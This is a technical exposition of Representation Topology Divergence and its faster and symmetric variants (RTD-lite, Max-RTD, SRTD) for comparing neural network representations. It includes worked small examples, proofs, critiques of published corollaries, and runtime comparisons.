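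The minimum graph is needed because the shapes of X and Y at a given threshold need not contain one another, so there is no direct way to follow a cluster or a loop from one to the other. The shape of the minimum graph at that threshold contains both. Every cluster of X lies inside a single cluster of the minimum graph, and every loop of X is also a cycle there, though triangles may have filled it in. RTD requires paired inputs because taking the smaller of wᵢⱼ and w̃ᵢⱼ is meaningful only if i and j are the same two inputs in both matrices.

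Wang and Hu describe the shape of the minimum graph as the union of the two shapes, which is true of the edges but not of the triangles. In the minimum graph of X and Z, inputs 1 and 2 join at threshold 1 because they are close in X, 1 and 3 join at threshold 1 because they are close in Z, and 2 and 3 join at threshold 9. The triangle 1, 2, 3 fills in at 9, although neither X nor Z contains it at that threshold. The minimum graph also usually doesn't correspond to any cloud of points. In the same example, inputs 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and so are 2 and 4, but 1 and 4 are 11 apart, which is impossible for points in space. The Vietoris–Rips filtration still works because it requires only a weight for each edge.

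### Merged clusters and extra loops

The first comparison is between X and Y, starting from X. The clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} form at threshold 1 in both X and the minimum graph. They merge at threshold 3 in the minimum graph, because inputs 2 and 3 are at distance 3 in Y, but stay separate until threshold 9 in X. This difference gives the interval [3, 9].

Starting from Y gives a different list of intervals. The minimum graph joins 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 at threshold 1, while Y joins each of these pairs only at threshold 4, so the interval [1, 4] appears twice. The remaining merger, through 2 and 3, happens at threshold 3 in both graphs, so it produces no interval.

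The difference between X and Z also includes a loop. In the earlier illustration with photographs of dogs and cats, X pairs the inputs by species and Z pairs them by setting, and the members of each pair are 1 apart. At threshold 1, the minimum graph therefore has four edges, 1–2 and 3–4 from X, and 1–3 and 2–4 from Z. These edges form a square with no diagonal, which is the loop.

Either of the two edges from Z is enough to merge X's dog cluster with its cat cluster. The other edge then connects clusters that are already joined, which closes a loop. Barannikov and colleagues treat this as a second merging, between two parts of the representation that a path already connects. Both differences last until threshold 9, when X merges its own two clusters and the diagonal 2–3 appears in the minimum graph and fills in the square. The interval [1, 9] therefore appears twice, once for the merger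 and once for the loop.

### A doubled set of points

With four inputs, one can find these intervals by inspection. For larger sets, subtracting one barcode from the other doesn't work, because the barcodes don't show whether a loop in the minimum graph is the same loop as one in w. Barannikov and colleagues instead construct a larger distance matrix whose ordinary barcode lists exactly the differences.

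Each input i has two copies in this matrix, i and i′, and there is one additional point O. The distances are as follows.

| Pair of points | Distance |
|---|---|
| i and j (first copies) | wᵢⱼ |
| i′ and j′ (second copies) | min(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ) |
| i and i′ (two copies of one input) | 0 |
| i and j′, with i < j | wᵢⱼ |
| i and j′, with i > j | ∞ |
| O and i | 0 |
| O and i′ | ∞ |

The second copies reproduce the minimum graph, and the first copies reproduce w. Because O is at distance 0 from every first copy, it fills in any structure they form. An edge between the first copies of i and j becomes one side of a triangle whose third vertex is O, and a loop of first copies becomes the rim of a filled cone.

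The remaining distances attach the second copies to this cone. Once t reaches wᵢⱼ, the four points i, j, j′ and i′ form a square with all its sides present, and the diagonal from i to j′ (for i < j) divides it into two filled triangles. One diagonal is enough to fill the square, so the matrix gives the other an infinite length. The filled cone then includes every edge of the minimum graph that w also contains, but not the edges that only w̃ has contributed so far.

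The difference between X and Y shows how this produces an interval. At threshold 3, the edge 2′–3′ appears. Consecutive points in the chain 2′–2–O–3–3′ are at distance 0, so the new edge completes the loop O–2–2′–3′–3–O. The loop stays open until threshold 9, when the edges 2–3 and 2–3′ appear and the triangles O–2–3, 2–3–3′ and 2–2′–3′ fill it in. The interval from 3 to 9 is the range of thresholds at which two clusters are separate in X but merged in the minimum graph.

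Every point in the doubled set is connected to O from the start, so the barcode in dimension 0 contains no differences. A difference between clusters appears instead as a loop in dimension 1.

This barcode is called the *R-Cross-Barcode* (Representations' Cross-Barcode). It resembles the barcode in Manifold Topology Divergence, but its connecting distances come from the pairing instead of a shared space. Wang and Hu point out that the construction computes *relative homology*, which describes the features of a larger shape when the smaller shape inside it is counted as already filled.

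### The exact sequence

The general statement behind the examples is an *exact sequence*, a chain of maps that fit together without gaps or overlaps. Fix a threshold t. Let H₀ and H₁ be the vector spaces whose dimensions are the number of clusters and the number of loops at that threshold, for w, for the minimum graph and for the doubled set. The relevant part of the sequence is

H₁(w) → H₁(min) → H₁(doubled) → H₀(w) → H₀(min) → 0.

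Exactness means that, at each position, the elements arriving from the left are precisely those that the next arrow sends to zero.

In the last part, the arrow from H₀(w) to H₀(min) takes each cluster of w to the cluster of the minimum graph that contains it. If the minimum graph merges two clusters of w, the arrow sends their difference to zero. *RTD-Lite* (Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a faster version of the measure, describes the elements sent to zero as generated by such pairs. The number of independent elements sent to zero is the number of clusters in w minus the number in the minimum graph. By exactness, each of these elements comes from a loop of the doubled set, such as the one through O above.

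The first part consists of loops in the minimum graph that w does not already have. Any loop of the doubled set that the next arrow sends to zero in H₀(w) must come from a loop of the minimum graph. By exactness one place further left, the loops that w already has map to zero in the doubled set's homology. A loop counts as one of w's if filled triangles of the minimum graph can turn it into a loop of w, even when the two loops run through different inputs.

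Adding the two parts gives the number of intervals in the one-dimensional R-Cross-Barcode that contain the threshold t:

(clusters of w − clusters of the minimum graph) + (loops of the minimum graph that are absent from w).

For X and Y, starting from X, the first bracket is 1 between thresholds 3 and 9, and the second is always 0. For X and Z, both brackets are 1 between thresholds 1 and 9.

The sequence continues to the left in higher dimensions with the same pattern. The two-dimensional R-Cross-Barcode records voids of the minimum graph that are absent from w, and loops of w that are filled in in the minimum graph. The one-dimensional barcode, which researchers normally use, therefore omits loops that exist in w but not in the minimum graph.

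### From the barcode to a score

Barannikov and colleagues regard the barcode itself as the more precise tool, since it shows how many differences there are and at which distances. For a single number they add up the lengths of its intervals,

RTD₁(w, w̃) = Σ (death − birth),

over all intervals of the one-dimensional R-Cross-Barcode. They chose the sum on the basis of experiments and of a relation to the earth mover's distance, another name for the 1-Wasserstein distance. Exchanging w and w̃ leaves the minimum graph as it is but compares it with the other representation. The usual score averages the two directions:

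RTD = (RTD₁(w, w̃) + RTD₁(w̃, w)) / 2.

For the three small representations this gives:

| Pair | Intervals from the first | Intervals from the second | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | [3, 9] | [1, 4], [1, 4] | 6 |
| X and Z | [1, 9], [1, 9] | [1, 9], [1, 9] | 16 |
| Y and Z | [1, 4], [1, 4] | [3, 9] | 6 |

RTD places X and Z further apart than X and Y, in agreement with CCA, CKA and RSA, even though the bottleneck distance between X and Z was 0. Less expectedly, the last row shows that RTD places Y equally far from X and Z, while linear CKA is 0.83 for X and Y and only 0.34 for Y and Z. Y has the same order along the line as X, which affects CKA, but RTD does not account for order as such. The two RTD values are equal because, compared with either X or Z, Y bridges the middle gap at threshold 3 and spreads out the pairs.

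The table also shows that the sum discards the number and type of differences. One difference of length 6 gives the same total as two of length 3. In the comparison of X and Z, a merger and a loop each contribute 8 to the score of 16, but these contributions can't be separated from the score alone.

A full data set is too large for this calculation, so the published algorithm works on random samples. With the default settings and both directions, the steps are these:

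1. Draw 500 inputs at random and compute their distance matrices in both representations.
2. Divide each matrix by its 0.9 quantile.
3. Form the minimum graph and the doubled matrix.
4. Compute the one-dimensional barcode and add up the lengths of its intervals.
5. Do the same with the two representations exchanged, and average the two sums.
6. Repeat the procedure for 10 random draws and average the results.

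Barannikov and colleagues found that 10 draws are usually enough for common data sets. But sampling limits how small a structure the score can reflect. If 20 of 10,000 images form a tight cluster, a draw of 500 includes on average only one of them, which isn't enough to show that the cluster exists. More draws reduce the random variation of the score but don't make such small clusters detectable.

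### What a score of zero guarantees

If two representations assign the same points to the same inputs, their R-Cross-Barcode is empty and the score is zero. More usefully, Barannikov and colleagues prove that if the sums are zero in every dimension from 1 upwards, and in both directions, the two representations have identical barcodes in every dimension and their features are in the same places. At each threshold, the clusters, loops and voids of either representation correspond one to one with those of the minimum graph that contains it.

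Barcodes computed separately cannot provide the second half of this guarantee. X and Z satisfy the first half but still have a score of 16.

RTD can be zero even when distances differ between the two representations. For example, three inputs might lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2 in one representation, while in the other the line bends to a right angle at the middle input, so the outer inputs are 1.41 apart instead of 2. In both representations, the three inputs join into one cluster at threshold 1 and no loop ever forms, so every R-Cross-Barcode is empty. By design, RTD does not detect such bending, because the bend changes neither the clusters nor the loops.

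The condition that the sums vanish in every dimension also matters, because the usual score covers only dimension 1. Suppose that four inputs lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 in the first representation, and at the corners of a rhombus whose sides and short diagonal all have length 1 in the second. The square has a loop from threshold 1 to 1.41. The rhombus has none, because its short diagonal appears at the same threshold as its sides. The minimum graph also contains this diagonal at length 1, so it has no loop either. All three have the same clusters at every threshold. Without quantile scaling, the one-dimensional sums are therefore zero in both directions, although only one representation has a loop. The difference appears only in dimension 2, as a loop of the square that is filled in by the minimum graph.

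So the usual score responds to an extra loop in the minimum graph but can miss one that the second representation closes up. Computing the two-dimensional barcode as well would fix this, but it would take much more computation because it involves tetrahedra as well as triangles.

Scores are rarely exactly zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing about scores that are merely small. Walch (2025), in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, tested one consequence of this with autoencoders, which compress each data point to fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Researchers have used RTD as a training loss for autoencoders to keep the compressed data topologically close to the original. Walch examined whether the reconstruction preserved torsion, a property of some loops that bound no surface when traversed once but do when traversed several times. Barcodes such as those of RTD do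 not record torsion as such, because the software computes with only the numbers 0 and 1 instead of all integers.

Walch trained an RTD autoencoder 40 times on a double-loop point cloud. In 25 of the runs, the output had torsion, as the original did. These 25 included all three runs with the lowest reconstruction error but only one of the three with the lowest RTD loss. On a triple loop, no run reproduced the torsion. Walch concluded that a low RTD loss doesn't indicate whether torsion survives, and suggested that the location of the remaining errors matters as well as their total size.

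The test is somewhat indirect evidence about RTD, because the loss compares the original data with the compressed version, while Walch looked for torsion in the reconstruction, which also depends on the second half of the network. Torsion is also fragile. In another of Walch's experiments, slightly shifting 10 points in a cloud of 600 made it vanish. Still, the general caution seems right, since a small sum may consist of many negligible differences or of one that matters for the task.

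### When one representation collapses to a point

At the opposite extreme, one layer may map all inputs to the same point. Every entry of w̃ is then zero, and so is every weight in the minimum graph, which forms a solid block from the start. Barannikov and colleagues show that the R-Cross-Barcode from w then equals the ordinary barcode of w, moved up by one dimension. The clusters of w appear in dimension 1 and its loops in dimension 2. (The one cluster that never ends drops out, since the minimum graph has it too.)

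For X, the one-dimensional barcode again consists of the merge thresholds, as the intervals [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 9], with a total length of 11. For the collapsed representation, the barcode is empty because the representation coincides with the minimum graph, so the sum is 0. The average of the two sums is 5.5.

One can therefore regard the R-Cross-Barcode as an extension of the ordinary barcode. An ordinary barcode measures how far a representation is from having no structure, and the R-Cross-Barcode measures how far it is from having the structure it would gain by adding the close pairs of another representation. The case of a completely collapsed layer is a little artificial, though, because the layer's 0.9 quantile is zero and the first step of the algorithm would divide by it.

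### Two directions

The collapsed layer also shows most clearly how much the direction can matter, with 11 one way and 0 the other. Such gaps occur in less extreme cases too. Wang and Hu compared a single round cluster of 300 points with versions they had split into several clusters. The two directional sums differed by 13.1 for two clusters and by 7.7 for twelve.

The cluster count given above explains part of this. Summing the excess clusters of w over all thresholds gives the length of its minimum spanning tree minus the length of the minimum graph's tree, and the same holds for w̃. Both directions use the same minimum graph, so the cluster contributions to the two sums differ by exactly the difference in length between the trees of w and w̃. The trees of X and Y both have length 11, which is why both directions gave 6 even though the intervals were different. After distances are scaled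 down by the quantile, a cloud with tight, widely separated clusters has a short tree, while a single diffuse cluster has a long one.

Wang and Hu object that averaging the two directions is a makeshift, adopted without explaining when and why they differ. Their symmetric version, SRTD, replaces the two computations with one. But the two directions are informative when read separately. A large sum from w and a small one from w̃ means that w̃ is already close to the minimum graph, so it has joined most of what either representation joins. This information is lost in the average, and the collapsed layer's average of 5.5 would look like a moderate difference of an unspecified kind.

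### No fixed scale

Unlike CKA and RSA, RTD has no upper bound, so a score of 16 can't be judged large or small by itself. Wang and Hu consider this the more basic weakness because it makes scores hard to compare across studies.

One cause is the number of inputs. Suppose we add a second group of four inputs, far away from the first, and arrange it the same way, by species in one representation and by setting in the other. The score for X and Z (without quantile scaling) doubles from 16 to 32, although the kind of disagreement and the share of inputs it affects haven't changed. Scores from samples of 100 inputs are therefore not comparable with scores from samples of 500, and Barannikov and colleagues used different sample sizes in different experiments.

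The size of the distances is the other cause, and the 0.9 quantile removes only part of its effect. If one input among 500 drifts away from all the others in the first representation but stays among them in the second, it changes only 499 of the 124,750 distances, or 0.4 percent, so the quantile hardly moves. The minimum graph connects this input early because it is close to other inputs in the second representation. In the graph of the first representation, it remains a separate cluster until the threshold reaches its distance to the nearest other input. The resulting interval grows with that distance, so a single input can raise the score without limit. When Wang and Hu compared language models using the faster versions of RTD, they reported that a few very long intervals dominated the sums.

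They call the quantile scaling "inherently heuristic", which is fair because a different quantile would give different scores and no theorem justifies choosing 0.9 in particular. But comparing thresholds between two layers requires some choice of scale, because min(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ) has no meaning when the two distances are in different units.

### Is RTD a distance?

A mathematical distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. This matters when researchers use similarity scores to draw a map of many networks, where nearby points represent similar networks.

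Barannikov and colleagues drew such a map for 90 language models chosen at random from NAS-Bench-NLP, a collection of 14,322 recurrent architectures trained on the same text. The paired inputs were 10,000 words, which each model represents as vectors with 400 entries. To save time, they averaged each score over 10 random batches of 100 words, with a relative standard deviation of about 8 percent. The triangle inequality held for 97 percent of the triples of architectures, and they concluded that RTD is approximately a metric in this case.

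Ninety architectures form 117,480 triples, so 3 percent is still about 3,500 violations. Random variation between batches may cause some of them, but violations can also occur without it, as X, Y and Z show. The score from X to Z is 16, while the scores from X to Y and from Y to Z are 6 each and add up to only 12. Dividing by the 0.9 quantiles first doesn't remove this violation.

The violation comes from the loop, which arises only when the edges of X and Z are combined in one minimum graph and accounts for 8 of the 16. Comparing X with Y or Y with Z produces no loop. The mergers alone would give 8 for the direct comparison and 12 for the path through Y, which is consistent with the inequality. Four points are too few to generalize from, and the word embeddings suggest that violations are uncommon in at least one realistic setting. However, that check covers only one family of models and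 small batches. It supports maps like those Barannikov and colleagues drew more than it supports algorithms whose correctness depends on the inequality.

### Cost

In the worst case, the time needed to compute a barcode grows with the cube of the number of simplices (edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). A sample of 500 inputs forms about 21 million triangles in one representation. Doubling the set of points for RTD raises this to about 83 million, even after leaving out triangles with an infinite side. With 1,000 inputs, the doubled set forms about 666 million.

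Computing the barcode typically takes far less time than the worst case. Barannikov and colleagues note that, for real data, the matrix recording which edges border which triangles is mostly zeros, and that GPU software processes it quickly. By their account, computing the barcode then takes about as long as computing the distances between high-dimensional activations. Layer width affects only the time needed to compute those distances, since the barcode calculation starts from the finished distance matrices.

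RTD is slower than CKA. On one set of synthetic clouds with 300 points each, the comparisons took 19.7 seconds with RTD, 0.07 seconds with CKA and 83 seconds with IMD, whose noisy scores were averaged over 100 runs. On another set with 500 points, RTD took 144 seconds and CKA took 0.7 seconds.

Wang and Hu found RTD too slow to compute on 1,000 inputs when they compared the layers of ten small image classifiers. The computation would have taken several days, so they used 500 inputs. Their experiment covered eight layers and 45 pairs of networks, or 2,880 layer comparisons, so a single score probably took minutes. The default settings are therefore practical for one pair of layers, but computation time becomes a serious obstacle when a study compares every layer of many networks, or when RTD serves as a training loss and must be recomputed at every step.

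## Faster and symmetric versions of RTD

Most of the computation in RTD involves triangles, which are needed only for loops. A minimum spanning tree (MST) is enough for clusters, so Tulchinskii and colleagues developed RTD-lite, a faster version that compares only how clusters merge. Wang and Hu's Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD) replaces the two directions of RTD with a single comparison between the minimum graph and a second combined graph, the maximum graph.

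### Intervals from two trees

RTD-lite begins as RTD does, by scaling both distance matrices and forming the minimum graph. (The examples below skip the scaling unless they mention it.) It then builds two minimum spanning trees, one for w and one for the minimum graph, and goes through the edges of the minimum graph's tree from shortest to longest. For each edge e, the steps are these:

1. Join the inputs by the edges of the minimum graph's tree that came before e, and by nothing else.
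2. Add the edges of w's tree, shortest first, until a path connects the two ends of e.
3. Record an interval from the length of e to the length of the last edge added.

The interval begins at the length where the minimum graph merges two clusters and ends at the length where w connects them too. For X = (0, 1, 10, 11) and Y = (0, 4, 7, 11), the minimum graph's tree has the edges 1–2 and 3–4 of length 1 and the edge 2–3 of length 3. Starting from X, the edges 1–2 and 3–4 give intervals of length zero, which are discarded, because they also have length 1 in X. Inputs 2 and 3 become connected in X only at length 9, which gives [3, 9]. Starting from Y gives [1, 4] twice. The full R-Cross-Barcode gives the same intervals.

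Step 1 prevents double counting, for example with X and Z = (0, 10, 1, 11). Their minimum graph has four edges of length 1, and its tree uses three of them, say 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. The edge 1–3 gives the interval [1, 9], because inputs 1 and 3 stay separate in X until threshold 9. Inputs 2 and 4 also stay separate in X until threshold 9, but with 1–2 and 1–3 already in place, X's short edge 3–4 completes a path between them at threshold 1. Without step 1, the edge 2–4 would give [1, 9] a second time, although X has only one gap.

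### The shortcut for the sum

If only the total length matters, no intervals are necessary. Writing MST(w) for the total length of w's tree,

RTD-lite(w, w̃) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, w̃)).

The births of the intervals are the edge lengths of the minimum graph's tree, so they add up to its total length. The deaths add up to the length of w's tree if every edge of that tree ends exactly one interval. Suppose an edge f of w's tree ends the interval that belongs to e. Then f completed a path between the two ends of e whose other edges were already in place. In every later round, e is in place from the start, so e and the rest of the path connect the two ends of f before the procedure reaches f. Adding f then connects nothing new, so f can't end another interval. Both trees have n − 1 edges, so each edge of w's tree ends exactly one interval.

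For X and Y, the shortcut gives 11 − 5 = 6 in either direction, the same as RTD. Averaged over both directions, the score is

RTD-lite = (MST(w) + MST(w̃)) / 2 − MST(min(w, w̃)).

The time to compute it grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is the number of entries in each distance matrix. The interval version takes only slightly longer, because its extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function, stays below 5 for any data set that could exist.

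### What RTD-lite leaves out

For X and Z, RTD-lite is 11 − 3 = 8, whereas RTD is 16. The difference of 8 comes from the loop that the edges of X and Z form together. The minimum graph's tree uses three of the loop's four edges, and the fourth connects inputs already in one cluster, so it does not affect RTD-lite.

Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the R-Cross-Barcode as containing the RTD-lite intervals plus additional ones for loops. The total length of its intervals is always at least that of the RTD-lite intervals, so RTD-lite never exceeds RTD on the same inputs, but the individual intervals don't always match. Suppose that inputs 2, 1, 4 and 3 lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 in the first representation, and that in the second, inputs 2 and 3 are 1 apart and all other distances are at least 3. The minimum graph merges {1, 2} with {3, 4} at threshold 1 through edge 2–3, while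 the first representation merges them at threshold 2 through edge 1–4, so the RTD-lite interval is [1, 2]. At threshold 2, edge 1–4 also forms a loop with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which stays open until threshold 3. The R-Cross-Barcode therefore has a single interval, [1, 3], which starts as a difference between clusters and continues as a difference between loops.

How much this matters in practice depends on the representations. Tulchinskii and colleagues trained four graph neural networks, which learn from data with links between items, on a network of computer products, and compared each layer during training with its final state. They found that RTD-lite and RTD mostly rose and fell together, except in one of the architectures, GraphSAGE, and they attributed that difference to loops. When they deliberately corrupted the links, the two scores again agreed well. RTD-lite therefore seems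 a reasonable substitute when loops are unlikely to matter, though checking whether they do requires the full RTD.

### The maximum graph

The minimum graph joins two inputs if they are close in at least one representation. The *maximum graph* takes the larger distance for every pair, max(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ), and so joins two inputs only if they are close in both. For X and Y it looks like this:

| max(w, w̃) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
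|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

At any threshold, the shape of the maximum graph is the intersection of the two representations' shapes. This holds for filled triangles as well as edges, since a triangle has all its sides in the maximum graph only if it has them in both representations. The shape of the minimum graph always matches the union of the two shapes in its edges, but not always in its filled triangles.

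The comparison of a representation with the maximum graph first appeared as a variant of RTD in *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (2023), which used RTD to train autoencoders. Wang and Hu named it Max-RTD. In dimension 1, the number of its intervals that contain a given threshold is

(clusters of the maximum graph − clusters of w) + (loops of w that are absent from the maximum graph).

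RTD starting from w measures connections that are present in w̃ but missing in w, and Max-RTD starting from w measures the reverse. Starting from X, Max-RTD gives the interval [1, 4] twice, because X pairs up its inputs at threshold 1 and Y does so only at threshold 4. RTD gave the same intervals starting from Y.

However, Max-RTD isn't just RTD with the roles exchanged, because clusters merge in the maximum graph only through edges that both representations share. Take four inputs evenly spaced on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one representation and at 2, 0, 3 and 1 in another. In both, all four inputs join into one cluster at threshold 1. Every pair of inputs is adjacent in one of the two orders, so all the distances in the minimum graph are 1 and it has no loops. RTD is therefore 0, its value for identical representations, while linear CKA is 0, its value for unrelated ones. No pair is adjacent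 in both orders, so every distance in the maximum graph is greater than 1. Its minimum spanning tree has three edges of length 2, while each representation's own tree has three of length 1, so Max-RTD is 6 − 3 = 3. Both representations have the same set of distances, so quantile scaling changes the value of Max-RTD but leaves RTD and linear CKA at 0.

### Comparing the intersection with the union

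The shapes of w and w̃ both contain the maximum graph's shape and lie inside the minimum graph's shape. SRTD compares the maximum and minimum graphs' shapes directly. It uses RTD's doubled set of points, with the maximum graph's distances between the first copies and the minimum graph's distances between the second copies. Exchanging w and w̃ changes neither graph, so one barcode suffices. The total length of its bars in dimension 1 comes from clusters that are merged in the minimum graph but separate in the maximum graph, and from loops found only in the minimum graph.

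The faster version, SRTD-lite, is again a difference between two tree lengths:

SRTD-lite = MST(max(w, w̃)) − MST(min(w, w̃)).

For X and Y, the tree length is 11 for each representation, 5 for the minimum graph and 17 for the maximum graph, so SRTD-lite is 12. Its intervals are [1, 4], [1, 4] and [3, 9], which are all the differences that RTD detects in either direction.

Wang and Hu's main theorem relates the three divergences. For every dimension i,

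RTDᵢ(w, w̃) + Max-RTDᵢ(w, w̃) − SRTDᵢ(w, w̃) = a remainder that is never negative.

The proof uses an exact sequence, as in the theory of RTD, to track features through the three nested shapes. In dimension 1, the remainder comes from loops that exist in w, are absent from the maximum graph, and are already filled in the minimum graph. For instance, inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 might form a square with sides of length 1 in w. If the distance between 1 and 4 is 2 in w̃, the loop loses that side in the maximum graph. If the distance between 1 and 3 is also reduced to 1 in w̃, this diagonal fills the square in the minimum graph. Max-RTD from w counts the loop over the interval [1, 1.41], but SRTD compares only the shapes from the maximum and minimum graphs, neither of which has the loop.

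Wang and Hu write that the sum of RTD and Max-RTD is strictly greater than SRTD, but the sum can equal SRTD, as it does for X and Y. In their experiment with a single cluster and its split versions, they report a gap of at most 3.3 percent in one direction and at most 0.34 percent in the other, where it was zero for two clusters.

SRTD still misses some differences that RTD misses. For example, the one-dimensional SRTD is also 0 for the square and the rhombus that RTD does not distinguish. The square's loop is present in their maximum graph and filled in their minimum graph, but this difference appears only in dimension 2.

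### Where the asymmetry comes from

In the same experiment, Wang and Hu observed that the asymmetry of Max-RTD has the opposite sign to that of RTD. With two clusters, the difference between the two directions was 13.10 for RTD and −12.38 for Max-RTD. With twelve clusters, the differences were 7.69 and −7.33.

The tree lengths explain this pattern. As with the cluster part of RTD, the two directions of RTD-lite differ by MST(w) − MST(w̃). Each direction of Max-RTD-lite subtracts one representation's tree length from that of the same maximum graph, so the two directions differ by MST(w̃) − MST(w). These differences have opposite signs, so the two asymmetries cancel exactly in the lite versions.

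Wang and Hu instead attribute the asymmetry of RTD to the small remainders in their theorem, which they call private features of each representation. Their figures don't support this. With two clusters, the private features account for the 0.71 by which the two asymmetries fail to cancel, but not for the 13.10. In dimension 1, the private features don't enter RTD, which registers only loops that are open in the minimum graph.

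### The published ordering

For the lite versions, the remainder is zero, because it consists of loops. Splitting the difference between the outer two trees at the tree of w gives

SRTD-lite = [MST(max) − MST(w)] + [MST(w) − MST(min)] = Max-RTD-lite(w, w̃) + RTD-lite(w, w̃).

Wang and Hu state this as a corollary. They then state a second corollary, that Max-RTD-lite ≥ SRTD-lite ≥ RTD-lite after averaging over both directions. The two corollaries are incompatible unless RTD-lite is zero. SRTD-lite is the largest of the three because it is the sum of the other two, which are nonnegative.

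The proof they give is sound but establishes something else. Consider the graphs at a fixed threshold. The minimum graph results from adding to w the edges that only w̃ has, and adding the same edges to the maximum graph produces w̃. An added edge either merges two clusters or connects inputs that are already in one cluster. The more edges a graph has, the more likely the second case, so these edges merge at least as many clusters when added to the maximum graph as when added to w:

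clusters(max) − clusters(w̃) ≥ clusters(w) − clusters(min).

This property of the number of clusters is called *supermodularity*. The length of a spanning tree is the number of clusters minus one, added up over all thresholds. Summing the inequality in this way and rearranging gives

MST(max) + MST(min) ≥ MST(w) + MST(w̃).

The left side minus the right side is exactly the averaged Max-RTD-lite minus the averaged RTD-lite. The correct conclusion is therefore that Max-RTD-lite is at least as large as RTD-lite. Half of SRTD-lite is the mean of the two and lies midway between them. The three small representations give these values:

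| Pair | MST(min) | MST(max) | RTD-lite | Max-RTD-lite | SRTD-lite | Half of SRTD-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 5 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| X and Z | 3 | 29 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| Y and Z | 5 | 23 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 9 |

Wang and Hu probably plotted half of SRTD without mentioning it. They describe the SRTD-lite curve as perfectly centered between the other two, which is true of half the score. By the definitions, SRTD should be roughly twice RTD or more when differences between clusters dominate, but their tables list an ordinary autoencoder with an RTD of 6.43 and an SRTD of 6.46 on one data set, and 6.13 for both on another. Halving doesn't affect how SRTD ranks pairs of representations, but anyone comparing an SRTD value with an RTD value needs to know whether the SRTD value has been halved.

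For the full versions, SRTD in dimension 1 is also at least as large as RTD. Max-RTD can exceed SRTD, but only if the remainder is larger than RTD, as in the broken square example.

The table also shows that SRTD-lite places Y closer to X than to Z, in agreement with CKA, whereas RTD placed Y equally far from both. Inputs 1 and 3 are side by side in Z but 7 apart in Y. In Y, they still join the same cluster by threshold 4 through input 2, and the minimum graph reflects only that cluster. The maximum graph doesn't join them directly until threshold 7.

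### The triangle inequality again

RTD violated the triangle inequality for X, Y and Z because of a loop, which suggests that RTD-lite might satisfy it. It always does, by the same argument about added edges. Let A, B and C be the distance matrices of three representations. Adding C's edges to B merges at least as many clusters as adding them to the minimum graph of A and B, and it follows that

MST(min(A, B)) + MST(min(B, C)) ≤ MST(B) + MST(min(A, C)).

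Inserting this into the formula for the averaged RTD-lite shows that the score from A to C is at most the sum of the scores from A to B and from B to C. The inequality still holds with quantile scaling, because each representation is scaled separately. But all three comparisons must use the same inputs, so averages over different random samples could violate the inequality.

SRTD-lite does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, three inputs could lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line in the first representation, and at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 in the second. In the third, inputs 1 and 3 could be 1 apart, with input 2 at a distance of 2 from both. Without scaling, SRTD-lite is 0 between the first and second representations and 1 between the second and third, but 2 between the first and third. RTD-lite is therefore safer than SRTD-lite for mapping many networks or for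 algorithms that assume a true distance, although it can still give different representations a score of 0.

### Running times

Tulchinskii and colleagues timed the measures on an image classifier's activations for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while RTD ran out of GPU memory. CKA was fast when there were few inputs. In a separate comparison of convolutional network layers, RTD-lite was about six times faster than RTD. RTD-lite is also quick on small point clouds. It took an average of 0.07 seconds per layer to compare two versions of a language model on a text of about 320 tokens, which allowed them to run 64,000 such comparisons.

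RTD-lite's tenfold speed advantage over CKA depends on how one computes CKA. Tulchinskii and colleagues say that CKA's running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs, which is true if the program stores the n-by-n tables of similarities and centers them by multiplying whole matrices. Linear CKA can avoid both steps, because it can be computed from YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, matrices whose size is the number of neurons. For two layers of 512 neurons and 50,000 inputs, these three products take about 39 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while the cubic method takes more than 100 trillion. If a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, as a flattened convolutional layer may, the n-by-n tables require less computation, but subtracting each neuron's mean beforehand still avoids the cubic step. The experiment shows that a topological comparison of 50,000 inputs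 is feasible, but not that RTD-lite is faster than a well-implemented linear CKA.

The next limit is memory, because RTD-lite needs a distance matrix for each representation and another for the minimum graph. With 50,000 inputs, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. With a million inputs, each would take 4 terabytes, so sampling would again be necessary.

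SRTD saves time mainly by avoiding the second direction. Wang and Hu used the divergences as training losses for an autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and measured the total training time on one GPU:

| Training loss | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| RTD | 7,209 |
| SRTD | 3,494 |
| RTD-lite | 1,498 |
| SRTD-lite | 1,183 |

SRTD halves the time because it needs one barcode instead of two. The saving is smaller for the lite versions, since SRTD-lite builds two trees and RTD-lite builds three. SRTD-lite was also faster in a separate timing test with 5,000 to 30,000 inputs. An earlier version of the work, *SRTD*, reported better accuracy as well as speed. Wang and Hu's later paper says that SRTD is not expected to dramatically outperform related losses, and presents it as a more efficient option of comparable quality.

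### Sample size, scale and long intervals

The scores from the faster and symmetric versions still have no fixed range. The lite versions add up n − 1 intervals, so larger samples tend to give larger totals. Adding a second, distant group of four inputs to X and Z doubles SRTD-lite from 26 to 52, just as it doubled RTD. Dividing by the number of inputs corrects for this case but not in general. When a larger sample fills the same region more densely, each input has closer neighbours and the tree's edges become shorter, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the cloud. Two layers whose clouds differ in dimension would therefore need different corrections.

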